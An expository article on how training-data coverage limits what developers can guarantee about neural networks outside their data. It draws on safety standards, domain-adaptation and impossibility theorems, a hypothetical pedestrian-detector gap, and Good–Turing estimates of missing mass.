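# Training-data coverage and the faithfulness of neural networks to their intended operating contexts

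## Training data as a stand-in for a specification

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers collect examples of a task and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the function's outputs fit the examples, rather than writing the rules themselves. Such networks detect pedestrians in camera images, predict the climb rates of aircraft and generate text.

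In conventional engineering, a specification states what a system must do and under which conditions. For a neural network, the training examples partly fill that role, and their quality limits what developers can know and promise about the finished product. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, call this a new paradigm for aviation, where engineers are used to specifying a function before they program it. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a model as "a learned specification derived from data" and warns that a system can misbehave even when its code is correct. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), some developers of systems based on language models encode their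 requirements directly as reference data sets and scoring rubrics, which they run as an executable specification.

### How examples become behaviour

Each training example is a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, the output that the developers want. Training usually starts from random weights w. The algorithm runs the examples through the network f, and a loss function ℓ measures how far each output lies from its label. The average loss over n examples is

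L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

The algorithm lowers L by changing the weights in many small steps. L is a sum over the training examples only, so a condition that appears in no example adds no term to L, and no training step directly corrects the network's behaviour there. That behaviour is a by-product of the other examples, the network's structure and its random starting weights.

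Developers keep some data out of this loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual division. Developers use a validation set to compare settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, and a test set to measure the finished model's performance. The test set must not overlap with the training or validation data, because the developers have already optimised the model for those. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market.

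A calibration set has a narrower use. Developers use its held-out examples to correct the confidence that many networks output with each answer. When a well-calibrated network gives 90 percent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that raw confidences are typically unreliable and need explicit correction, and that the correction works less well on inputs from outside the training distribution.

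### Terms for conditions and data

The *operating context* of a network is the full range of conditions in which its developers want it to work. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written description of that range: a set of parameters, the values each may take, and the relations between them. For a car, speed is a parameter, and the way the minimum turning radius depends on speed is a relation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that an ODD only approximates the real conditions, and experts find some relations almost impossible to define in advance. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a takeoff ODD that ends at Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound), which heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed at takeoff. If the developers want to include cargo aircraft, their operating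 context is wider than the ODD.

The process that collects training examples makes some inputs likely and others impossible. The *support* of the training distribution is the region of inputs to which this process gives positive probability, and questions of coverage concern this region. A finite data set never fills its support, so an input can lie inside the support and still resemble nothing in the data. The term "support set" in few-shot learning has an unrelated meaning. It refers to the handful of labelled examples that illustrate a new class the network must handle.

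*Coverage* describes how well a data set spans an operating context. It includes *completeness*, meaning that the data contain the relevant conditions and combinations of conditions, and *representativeness*, meaning that conditions occur in the data as often as developers expect them in operation. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire operational design domain (ODD), and developers define "sufficiently" in their own data requirements.

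Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A data set that matches ordinary street traffic may contain almost no wheelchair users, and adding more makes it more complete but less representative. Developers sometimes choose this trade-off because, as Abrecht and colleagues observe, a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one.

Training data are *correct* if their labels or target outputs are the ones the developers intend for the operating context. A *gap* is a part of the operating context with no training examples or too few. A network is *faithful* if it behaves as its developers intended throughout the operating context, including in the gaps.

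### Why a training set cannot replace a specification

The best-known argument about using training data in place of a specification comes from car safety. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component completely, refine the specification step by step, and verify each step against the one before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that replacing the specification with a training set breaks this assumption. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) developed the argument in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

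A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. "Brake for any pedestrian in the vehicle's path", for example, applies to pedestrians nobody has yet photographed. A training set is finite and may not represent the space of possible inputs. Even a representative set may contain few safety-critical cases, since these are often rare. Successful training is also not verification, because the trained model is "correct by construction" only with respect to the training set, and only up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Training data also contains no explicit requirements, so an engineer cannot trace a hazard to a requirement that rules it out.

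Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits verification and testing in practice. They went through the methods for both in ISO 26262, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and judged which remain usable. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods (0.50) and half of the testing methods (0.52) still apply, even if engineers can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, testing is nearly unaffected (0.97), while verification falls to 0.26. These scores rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of each method, but they separate two problems that critics of neural networks often treat as one: opacity, which mostly hurts verification, and the missing specification, which hurts testing as well.

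Salay and his co-authors, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, themselves offer a good reply to this criticism. Developers turn to learning precisely because nobody can write the specification. People can state some necessary conditions for being a pedestrian, but human categories of this kind seem to need examples as well as rules, so the function that recognizes pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". Abrecht and colleagues even consider it a virtue that neural networks need no explicit specification.

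The reply gives a reason for using training sets and changes what one can reasonably demand, but it does not supply the missing guarantee. In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues recommend requiring only partial specifications for perception tasks. A partial specification might state that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which a developer can use to filter out false detections. They also propose specifying the data set itself and using coverage as a surrogate for completeness, as software testers already do. For components with the highest safety demands, they doubt that better data alone can ever bring the error rate low enough, and they call for redundancy, such as several detectors with different training sets.

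Nearly a decade later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck", in which an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone spells out the context and the assumptions about the environment.

### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

Faithfulness depends on a distinction that Abrecht and colleagues take from Stellet and colleagues, between three kinds of behaviour, any two of which can differ. Intended behaviour is what people want from the system, specified behaviour is what someone has written down, and implemented behaviour is what the finished system does.

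Electric scooters show how intention and specification separate. Many data sets for object detection contain no scooter riders, because nobody foresaw them, and a detector would generally classify such a rider as a pedestrian. The detector then conforms to its list of classes, yet its developers would hardly want a car to expect walking pace from a scooter. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that some mismatch of this sort is unavoidable on public roads, which have infinitely many characteristics and keep changing. A system can pass every check against its specification and still fail at its purpose. (Their vocabulary differs: following ISO 26262, they use "intended" for what someone has explicitly stated and "aimed" for what people actually meant.)

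Neural networks trained on the same data can behave differently, and some may violate a safety requirement that the data respect. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, trained several networks of different sizes on the same highway data to suggest manoeuvres for a car. They first checked that the data contained no examples of the risky behaviour they were testing for. Then they used formal verification, a mathematical analysis of the whole network, to compute the largest sideways velocity that each network could suggest towards a lane with another vehicle in it. The maximum was about 0.5 metres per second for one network and 2.1 for another, and not all of the networks satisfied the safety property. The networks differed in size, so the data were not the only influence, and the examples left room for more than one behaviour. Cheng and colleagues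 conclude that engineers should treat data as a new type of specification, which itself needs validation, and should still prove explicit safety rules separately.

### A pedestrian detector with one missing combination

Gaps in training data can easily escape notice. In a hypothetical case, a team builds a pedestrian detector and writes an ODD with three factors: light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and pedestrian (adult or child). The ODD includes all eight combinations, and the team collects 10,000 labelled images.

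| Conditions | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 4,200 | 1,300 |
| Day, rain | 1,500 | 400 |
| Night, dry | 1,600 | 300 |
| Night, rain | 700 | 0 |

Each value is well represented, with 2,600 images at night, 2,600 in rain and 2,000 of children. The data also achieve pairwise coverage, since every pair of values appears, including 400 images of children in rain and 300 of children at night, but no image shows a child in rain at night.

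The team intends the detector to find that child. The written requirement "detect every pedestrian within the ODD" covers the child too, even if nobody thought of the case when writing it. The training set does not. The implemented behaviour will depend on how the network combines what it learned from children in daytime rain with what it learned from adults in rain at night. It may work perfectly well, but nothing in the data settles the matter. (Formal limits on learning make this precise.)

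Suppose the team now sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 images at random as a test set. The whole collection has no child in rain at night, so neither does the test set. Let e be the detector's miss rate over the seven combinations in the data, m its miss rate on the missing one, and q the share of real encounters that fall into the missing one. The miss rate on the road is

(1 − q)e + qm

The test set provides an estimate of e but no information about m. Suppose e and q are both 1 percent, and the other seven combinations occur on the road in the same proportions as in the data. The true miss rate is then 1 percent if the detector performs as well on the missing combination as on the rest, and about 2 percent if it misses every child in rain at night. The expected test result is 1 percent in both cases.

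Collecting a new test set in the same way does not solve the problem. If such encounters make up 1 percent of traffic, 10,000 random draws would almost certainly include some, so their absence suggests that the collection procedure excluded them. Perhaps the team never drove through residential streets on wet evenings. The combination then lies outside the support of the team's distribution, and another thousand trips on the same schedule will miss it again. If the combination is instead rare, say one encounter in 10,000, it could plausibly be missing by chance, since 10,000 independent images contain none about 37 percent of the time. A new test set of 2,000 images then has about an 82 percent chance of containing none.

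Training and test data sampled independently from the same source will both lack any conditions missing from that source, so statistical independence between them does not fix gaps in coverage. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes conditions outside that distribution. Guidance from the University of York tells developers to generate verification data independently, but to expose gaps in coverage, they must also choose the places, times and subjects independently.

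Serious projects still commonly use random splits. EASA's guidance includes a case from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, which trained a network on roughly 370 million samples to predict climb rates. The project set aside a random 5 percent for testing, which is enough for a statistically valid result according to the case description. This is surely true for typical flights. But the description leaves open how the model will perform with an unknown airport or aircraft type, and millions more samples from the same archive would do little to answer that.

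In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the pedestrian example in a driving simulator. They took a detector trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, and deliberately varied pedestrian size, clothing, distance and weather rather than sampling more images of the same kind. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. In moderate fog, which the researchers judged a plausible operating condition, it missed the child in all five runs.

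The researchers then trained the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children. In the scenarios that had failed before, the collision rate fell from 100 percent to zero in normal weather, and the rate of successful braking in fog rose from zero to 100 percent. A smaller update with 50 labelled failures made almost no difference. There were few test runs, and the researchers did not count how many children the original photographs contained. The added examples also came from the same simulator as the tests, so some of the improvement may have come from the detector adjusting to simulated images rather than from having children in the data.

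## What can be proved about inputs the training data never covered

Learning theory offers guarantees about new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Proving anything about inputs outside the support of that distribution requires a further assumption about the function that developers want the network to learn.

### The guarantee for matching distributions

Suppose that m labelled examples come independently from a distribution D, and that the finished classifier will meet inputs from the same D. Its training error is the share of the m examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new input from D wrong. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the classical bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis for classifiers with two possible outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

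true error ≤ training error + √( (4/m) · [V · ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ)] )

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and V is the VC dimension of the class of functions that training can choose from. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never do this for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects. With V = 10 and δ = 5 percent, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 19 percentage points for 10,000 examples, and by at most 2.3 points for a million. (For networks with millions of weights, V is usually so large that this particular formula is of little practical use.)

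The guarantee bounds the average error over D. If the true error is at most 1 percent, the classifier can still misclassify every input from a condition that makes up 1 percent of the inputs. More generally, the error rate in a condition that makes up a fraction q of the inputs can be as high as the overall error divided by q.

The average also moves when the mix of conditions moves. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives an exact identity for environments that switch between calm and crisis, as financial markets do:

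future error − error on the training mix = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error)

A model with an error of 1 percent in calm periods and 41 percent in crises has an average error of 1.8 percent if crises make up 2 percent of its training data. If crises later make up 20 percent of operation, its average error rises to 9 percent. Poudel tested a penalty based on this calculation on 25 years of stock indices. When the penalty was calculated from the share of crises that actually followed, it tracked the gap between training and later performance fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An estimate from the training period alone showed no significant correlation, since past data could show what a crisis looks like but not when the next would come.

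### Two worlds with the same training data

A condition that never appears in training poses a harder problem. Suppose a network learns to add two whole numbers from examples with at most five digits each. Ordinary addition fits these examples perfectly, but so does wraparound addition, which starts again from zero at one million, like a six-digit mileage counter. The two functions agree on every possible training example because two five-digit numbers add up to at most 199,998. They differ only when the sum reaches one million, which requires at least one number longer than five digits. For example, 700,000 + 600,000 is 1,300,000 in ordinary addition and 300,000 with wraparound.

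No learning algorithm can tell from these examples which function it should learn. The argument has five steps.

1. Imagine one world in which ordinary addition is correct and another in which wraparound addition is correct. Both worlds produce exactly the same labelled training examples.
2. A learning algorithm works only from its examples and perhaps some random choices, which do not depend on the world. For any given examples and random choices, it therefore produces the same network in both worlds.
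3. Wherever the two functions differ, that network can match at most one of them.
4. Let Δ be the probability that an input in operation falls where the functions differ. The network's error in the ordinary world and its error in the wraparound world then add up to at least Δ.
5. In at least one of the worlds, the error is therefore at least Δ/2.

If the inputs in operation are random pairs of six-digit numbers, the functions differ on about 60 percent of them, and every learner has an error of at least 30 percent in one of the worlds. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so a billion more five-digit sums would not lower it.

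This does not mean that a network will fail to learn ordinary addition. How networks behave without data is a separate, empirical question, and in practice they often do badly on longer numbers. If a network does learn addition, something other than the examples must explain why.

The same is true of the pedestrian detector trained without images of children in rain at night. A function that detects every pedestrian and one that misses only children in rain at night give identical labels to all 10,000 images. The team rules out the second function because they know what a pedestrian is, but the training set does not contain that knowledge.

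Poudel uses the same construction for a model trained only on calm periods. Two environments can generate identical calm data but differ in a crisis. The resulting minimum excess error is proportional to the product of the probability of entering a crisis and a measure of how far crisis inputs differ from calm ones.

### Bounding the error on a different distribution

Most real cases are less extreme, with training and operating distributions that differ but have something in common. The best-known bound for this situation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the operating distribution the target, T. For every classifier h in a class H,

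target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Developers can estimate the *source error* from ordinary labelled data.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how far apart the two distributions are relative to the class H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires no labels. In practice, developers train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence.

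The *best joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a classifier that does well on the target.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

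Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter for a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, so λ should be small, but each person receives different mail, so the divergence may be large.

When the source and target supports do not overlap, the bound becomes nearly useless, for a reason that depends on how flexible the class is. A very flexible class, such as that of a large network, may contain two classifiers that agree on all source inputs and disagree on all target inputs. The divergence is then 2, so the bound's half-divergence term is 1, which allows an error of 100 percent.

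With a rigid class, the divergence can be small even when the supports have nothing in common, and the difficulty then shows up in λ instead. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which closely spaced source and target points alternate along a line. All source points are labelled 0 and all target points 1. The class contains only thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of source points as of target points, so the divergence is close to zero. Yet a threshold that is right on all source points is wrong on nearly all target points, and λ is close to 1. Developers with no target labels would measure a low source error and a tiny divergence, and could not detect the problem.

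Some later bounds replace λ with the average difference between the source's labelling rule and the target's. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that this does not help where the supports differ. The source's labelling rule is undetermined at inputs the source never produces, so the average can take almost any value. They propose a bound that instead matches each source input with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair. This bound remains well defined without overlap, and developers can estimate it if they have labelled examples from the operating distribution. It also requires a limit on how fast the model's output and the loss can change as their inputs change (Lipschitz continuity).

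### Why a constant labelling rule is not enough

A bound can be loose, and perhaps a cleverer algorithm could succeed where the bound gives no assurance. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* closes off much of that hope. Its learner receives labelled source examples and also unlabelled target examples, so it knows which inputs will occur in operation and lacks only their labels. Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that researchers commonly make:

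- covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for any given input is the same in training and operation, and only the frequencies of inputs change;
- a small divergence between the unlabelled distributions;
- a small best joint error λ.

A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for successful learning, as the bound implies. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For covariate shift combined with a small λ, the paper proves that there are source and target distributions on which every learner can fail. For any algorithm and any number of examples, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half. Covariate shift combined with a small divergence is also insufficient.

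The proofs again use two worlds, with alternating source and target points. No input occurs in both distributions, so the assumption that an input's label stays the same across them constrains nothing. An engineer might argue for coverage by saying that "a child is a pedestrian in any weather." This is a statement of covariate shift, and although it is true, it guarantees nothing about a detector's performance in weather missing from its training data.

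These examples do not really depend on the supports being strictly separate. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point some very small probability makes the supports formally coincide without changing the outcome. A finite sample will hardly ever contain such points.

The paper also casts doubt on a popular remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the inputs in operation. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100 percent to almost zero in one constructed case, but raises it from zero to almost 100 percent in another. The two cases differ only in their target labels. They have the same labelled training distribution and the same unlabelled target distribution, so a learner cannot use its data to determine which case applies.

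### Growing the observed region level by level

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent treatment. It isolates the problem of coverage by assuming no noise and, at first, no random sampling. The observed part of the input space grows through a sequence of finite regions, X₁ ⊂ X₂ ⊂ X₃ and so on, which together contain every possible input. At level n, the learner receives the correct label of every input in Xₙ. It succeeds if it outputs a function that is correct everywhere, including on inputs it has not observed.

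For addition, Xₙ could contain all pairs of numbers with up to n digits. (The theory is written for two labels, so strictly speaking an input is an equation such as 27 + 35 = 62, labeled correct or incorrect. The examples below work in either form.) How large n must be before the learner gets addition right for numbers of any length depends on which functions are candidates and on whether one fixes the order of the regions in advance.

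Suppose the class of candidate functions is countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list, possibly an endless one. The learner can then always output the first function on the list that fits all labels so far. Every wrong function listed before the correct one differs from it somewhere, and the growing region eventually reaches that place, so the learner is right from some level on. Yang and colleagues prove that this works for countable classes and no others.

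The guarantee is weak because the level depends on the unknown target, and there is no way to tell when the learner has reached it. Suppose the candidates are ordinary addition and the versions that wrap around at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If ordinary addition is first on the learner's list and is correct, the learner is right from the first level. But after it has observed all numbers of up to n digits, the version that wraps around at 10ⁿ⁺¹ still fits every label, so the data never eliminate all the rivals. The learner succeeds because its list happens to put the correct function first, and that ordering is an assumption about the world. Yang and colleagues make the same point with a simpler class of functions.

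**Finite classes.** A stronger guarantee would give a single level that suffices for every candidate. For a given sequence of regions, such a level exists only if there are finitely many candidates. At that level, each candidate must label the observed region differently from every other, and a finite region can be labeled in only finitely many ways. For example, if the list of wraparound versions stops at one billion, all pairs of numbers with up to nine digits are enough to identify the correct candidate, but all pairs with up to eight digits are not.

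A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, can represent only finitely many functions. In principle, then, data on all inputs up to some finite length is enough to identify the correct one, though collecting that much data may not be feasible. Yang and colleagues review work on *length generalization*, which studies training on short inputs and testing on longer ones. The length needed depends on the kind of rule being learned. If the rule is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, and it needs at most q internal states, all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols are enough to identify it. For linear context-free grammars, no computable formula gives a sufficient length.

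These results all hold for one fixed sequence of regions. Yang and colleagues prove that when the class has more than two functions and the input space is infinite, no guarantee can hold for every way of dividing the inputs into observed and unobserved. For any number M, there is a sequence of regions on which every learner is still wrong about some target after M levels.

The proof needs only three candidate functions. Each assigns one of two labels, so at every input at least two of the three agree. Because there are infinitely many inputs, some pair must agree on infinitely many of them. An unlucky sequence begins with M of those inputs, and the two-world argument then completes the proof.

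A function that adds each column of digits but never carries agrees with ordinary addition on 234 + 512 and on infinitely many other sums, some of them thousands of digits long. A training set of a billion sums that require no carrying could include far longer numbers than the test set and still not distinguish the two functions.

A proof for one kind of gap therefore does not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues stress that a guarantee for longer inputs does not automatically cover deeper recursion, harder theorems or longer planning horizons, even for the same network architecture. Similarly, a proof that a car's detector works in heavier rain than its training data included would not show that it works in darkness.

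Allowing a small error avoids the impossibility only if the sequence of regions is fixed. In that case, any function that fits all the observed labels has an error no greater than the probability of meeting an input outside the observed region. This bound connects the theory to missing mass, which developers can sometimes estimate.

**Random sampling.** Yang and colleagues then return to training data that come at random from a distribution Q, with operation following a possibly different distribution P. If Q has full support, so that every possible input has some positive probability, and the class is finite, one sample size suffices for all targets and any desired accuracy. The reason is that any two of the k candidates differ on a set of inputs with probability at least α under Q, for some α above zero. The chance that n examples miss at least one of these sets is at most

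k(k − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ

which shrinks to zero as n grows. Once the sample has hit every set, only the correct function still fits.

The sample size guaranteed by the theorem is finite but may be impractically large. With three candidates and α = 0.001, about 4,800 examples reduce the chance of a miss to 5 percent. With α = 0.000001, it takes about 4.8 million. For realistic networks, k is astronomically large and α is unknown.

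Without full support, the guarantee can fail. For any class of at least three functions and any P with full support, there is a training distribution Q for which every learner, at every sample size, has some target on which its error exceeds a fixed positive amount with probability at least one half. The support of Q can be infinite, as the set of carry-free sums is. The deciding factor is therefore whether the support includes inputs on which the remaining candidates differ, not how many or how varied the possible training inputs are.

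### Assumptions that make extrapolation provable

The two-world argument behind these theorems requires two candidates that agree on the support and differ elsewhere. A strong enough assumption can exclude such pairs, and then the theorems do not apply.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, use smoothness to do this. They study *holomorphic* functions, which remain differentiable when their variables take complex values. If two such functions agree throughout a box, they also agree on the whole connected region where both are holomorphic. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which every variable runs from −1 to 1. The network operates in a larger box, and the test distribution may lie entirely outside the training box.

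How far one can extrapolate depends on how smooth the function is in each variable. Adcock and colleagues describe this with numbers b₁, b₂ and so on, where a larger value means less smoothness. If the larger box stretches every variable by the same factor ω, their main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · (b₁ + b₂ + …) < a fixed budget, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

The number p lies between 0 and 1, and the b values must also decline fast enough for the chosen p. If the conditions hold and the training labels are free of noise, then with high probability the largest error in the larger box shrinks roughly like m^(1 − 1/p) as the number of examples m grows, apart from logarithmic factors. For p = ½, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. For the same p, however, stretching the box by 10 percent multiplies the sum of the b values by about 2.8, and stretching it by 100 percent multiplies the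 sum by about 51. Doubling the box therefore limits the sum of the function's b values to about one-eighteenth of what a 10 percent stretch would permit.

Bounds that add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions cannot show that error outside the training distribution keeps falling as one collects more data, because the penalty stays the same. In experiments by Adcock and colleagues, this error did fall with more data, though more slowly than the error inside the distribution. They tested one network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another on the equations of fluid flow.

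The theorem is limited, as the paper acknowledges. Holomorphy is a strong assumption, and the networks in the proof are specially constructed to imitate polynomials, so they perform no better than those polynomials would. The assumption suits many problems in physics and engineering, but not a pedestrian detector, whose intended output is not even continuous because it jumps from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian".

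*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that for some tasks, training on a different distribution from the one met in operation gives better results, even when one chooses the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

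In this construction, each candidate function has a secret key of n bits, like a cipher. On almost all inputs, no efficient algorithm can predict the function's output without the key, but on n special inputs the function outputs the bits of the key. If training and operation both use uniformly random inputs, the special ones practically never appear. For n = 100, they make up less than one in 10²⁸ of all inputs. A training set drawn only from the special inputs reveals the key, which lets the learner compute the function on every input, even though the training set is very unrepresentative of operation.

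Pérez-Guijarro's example is artificial, and it is not known whether natural ones exist. It also depends on limited computing time, since with unlimited time a reasonable number of ordinary random examples would be enough. It still proves that a learner can succeed far outside its training support, and that a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than a faithful sample of the operating context. The learner succeeds only because it is given in advance the rule by which the key determines the function.

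### What a guarantee has to include

Each of these positive results depends on an assumption as well as on the data: that operation follows the training distribution, that one classifier does well on both distributions, that the target is on a short list, or that it is smooth to a known degree. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of candidate functions and the order in which the data reveal the input space. A developer's claim about uncovered conditions is therefore incomplete unless it states the assumption that links them to the covered ones.

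In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues set out three requirements for a good assumption: an expert in the field should be able to judge whether it holds for the task at hand, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Very few of the assumptions in use in 2010 seemed to them to meet all three.

The team with the pedestrian detector might assume that rain at night changes the appearance of children in the same way as that of adults. An expert could discuss that claim sensibly, but it would be difficult to express mathematically in terms of pixels, and the team's existing images cannot confirm it. The team would have to support it on other grounds, such as the optics of the camera, or collect images of children on rainy nights.

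## Estimating how much of the operating context is missing from the data

Without further assumptions, nobody can prove what a network will do in conditions its data never covered, but developers can sometimes estimate how often those conditions will occur. Their total probability is called the missing mass, and the number of conditions that appear only once in the sample gives a clue to its size.

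### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a team records 1,000 traffic scenes, sorts them into kinds, and finds 80 kinds with a single scene each. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, is

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations = 80 / 1,000 = 8 percent

About 8 in every 100 new scenes should therefore be of a kind the team has not recorded.

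Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain the estimate in *Just Wing It* as a leave-one-out procedure. The team removes one scene from the sample and treats it as the next scene to arrive. The scene counts as new if none of the other 999 is of the same kind. When the team repeats this for every scene, 80 of the 1,000 are new.

The estimate is fairly precise. Its average over many samples of n observations is within 1/n of the average missing mass. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, proved that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for large samples, whatever the distribution. For 1,000 scenes, this means a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most about 2.5 percentage points. They also proved that no method can guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points in the worst case.

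An estimate of 8 percent doesn't show which kinds are missing or how the network will handle them. But the missing 8 percent probably consists of at least dozens of rare kinds, because a kind that makes up 1 percent of traffic would be absent from 1,000 independent scenes only about four times in 100,000.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) builds on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random coupons one must draw to own a full set. The paper instead takes the size of the data set as given and estimates how common a scenario category can be and still be absent from it. In the simplest case, a single category that makes up 0.3 percent of traffic has about a 5 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 independent scenes. This limits the frequency of each missing category but not their combined frequency.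 Eighty unseen categories at 0.1 percent each would still add up to 8 percent of traffic.

### What the sample has to represent

Both calculations assume that the observations are independent draws from the real operating context. Recordings often violate this assumption because neighbouring frames resemble each other. If a camera saves ten frames of every scene, no kind of scene appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero no matter how much the team has missed.

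Pananjady and colleagues analyse this problem in a simple process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random new one. When the number of possible states is much larger than the sample, more than three quarters of the probability can be missing from the sample while the average Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. A larger sample does not help if it comes from an equally slow process with even more states. They fix this by leaving out a window of neighbours along with each observation, and counting the observation as new if its kind appears nowhere outside the window. The window must be longer than the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its earlier state. The accuracy then depends roughly on the number of observations divided by this time, so an hour of video contains far fewer effective observations than frames.

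Independent observations can also misrepresent the operating context if they are collected in the wrong places. In the pedestrian detector's 10,000 images, the rarest combination present appears 300 times, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If the images were independent draws from real traffic, the missing combination, a child in rain at night, would very probably make up less than 0.03 percent of encounters. But if the team's routes excluded that combination, the estimate puts no limit on how common it is in real traffic.

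Good–Turing estimation can measure gaps that arise by chance inside the support of the training distribution, but not gaps outside it. The estimate also applies only to the period when the data were collected. A data set from before electric scooters became common could have a tiny missing mass for the traffic of its time and still contain few or no scooters.

### Blind-spot mass

A condition with one or two training examples is no longer part of the missing mass, though the network may have learned little about it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to such cases. They divide the operating context into states and choose a threshold τ, the smallest number of examples they consider adequate. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples:

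B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the probability of state x in operation and N(x) the number of examples of it in the data. For τ = 1, this is the missing mass. (Pananjady and colleagues study nearly the same quantity under the name "small-count probability".)

Pal and colleagues then split a model's accuracy into two parts, much like the pedestrian detector's miss rate earlier:

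overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

If 30 percent of the probability is in blind states, and a model is right 95 percent of the time in supported states and 50 percent in blind ones, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5 percent.

The main experiments concern recognising activities, such as walking or climbing stairs, from wearable-sensor data. Pal and colleagues took two people's recordings from PAMAP2, a public data set, and cut them into 1,533 five-second windows. They began with one state per activity, then subdivided the states by the tilt of the chest sensor (six levels) and finally by the intensity of movement (three levels). The number of states that occurred in the data grew from 14 to 44 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also grew, although the data stayed the same.

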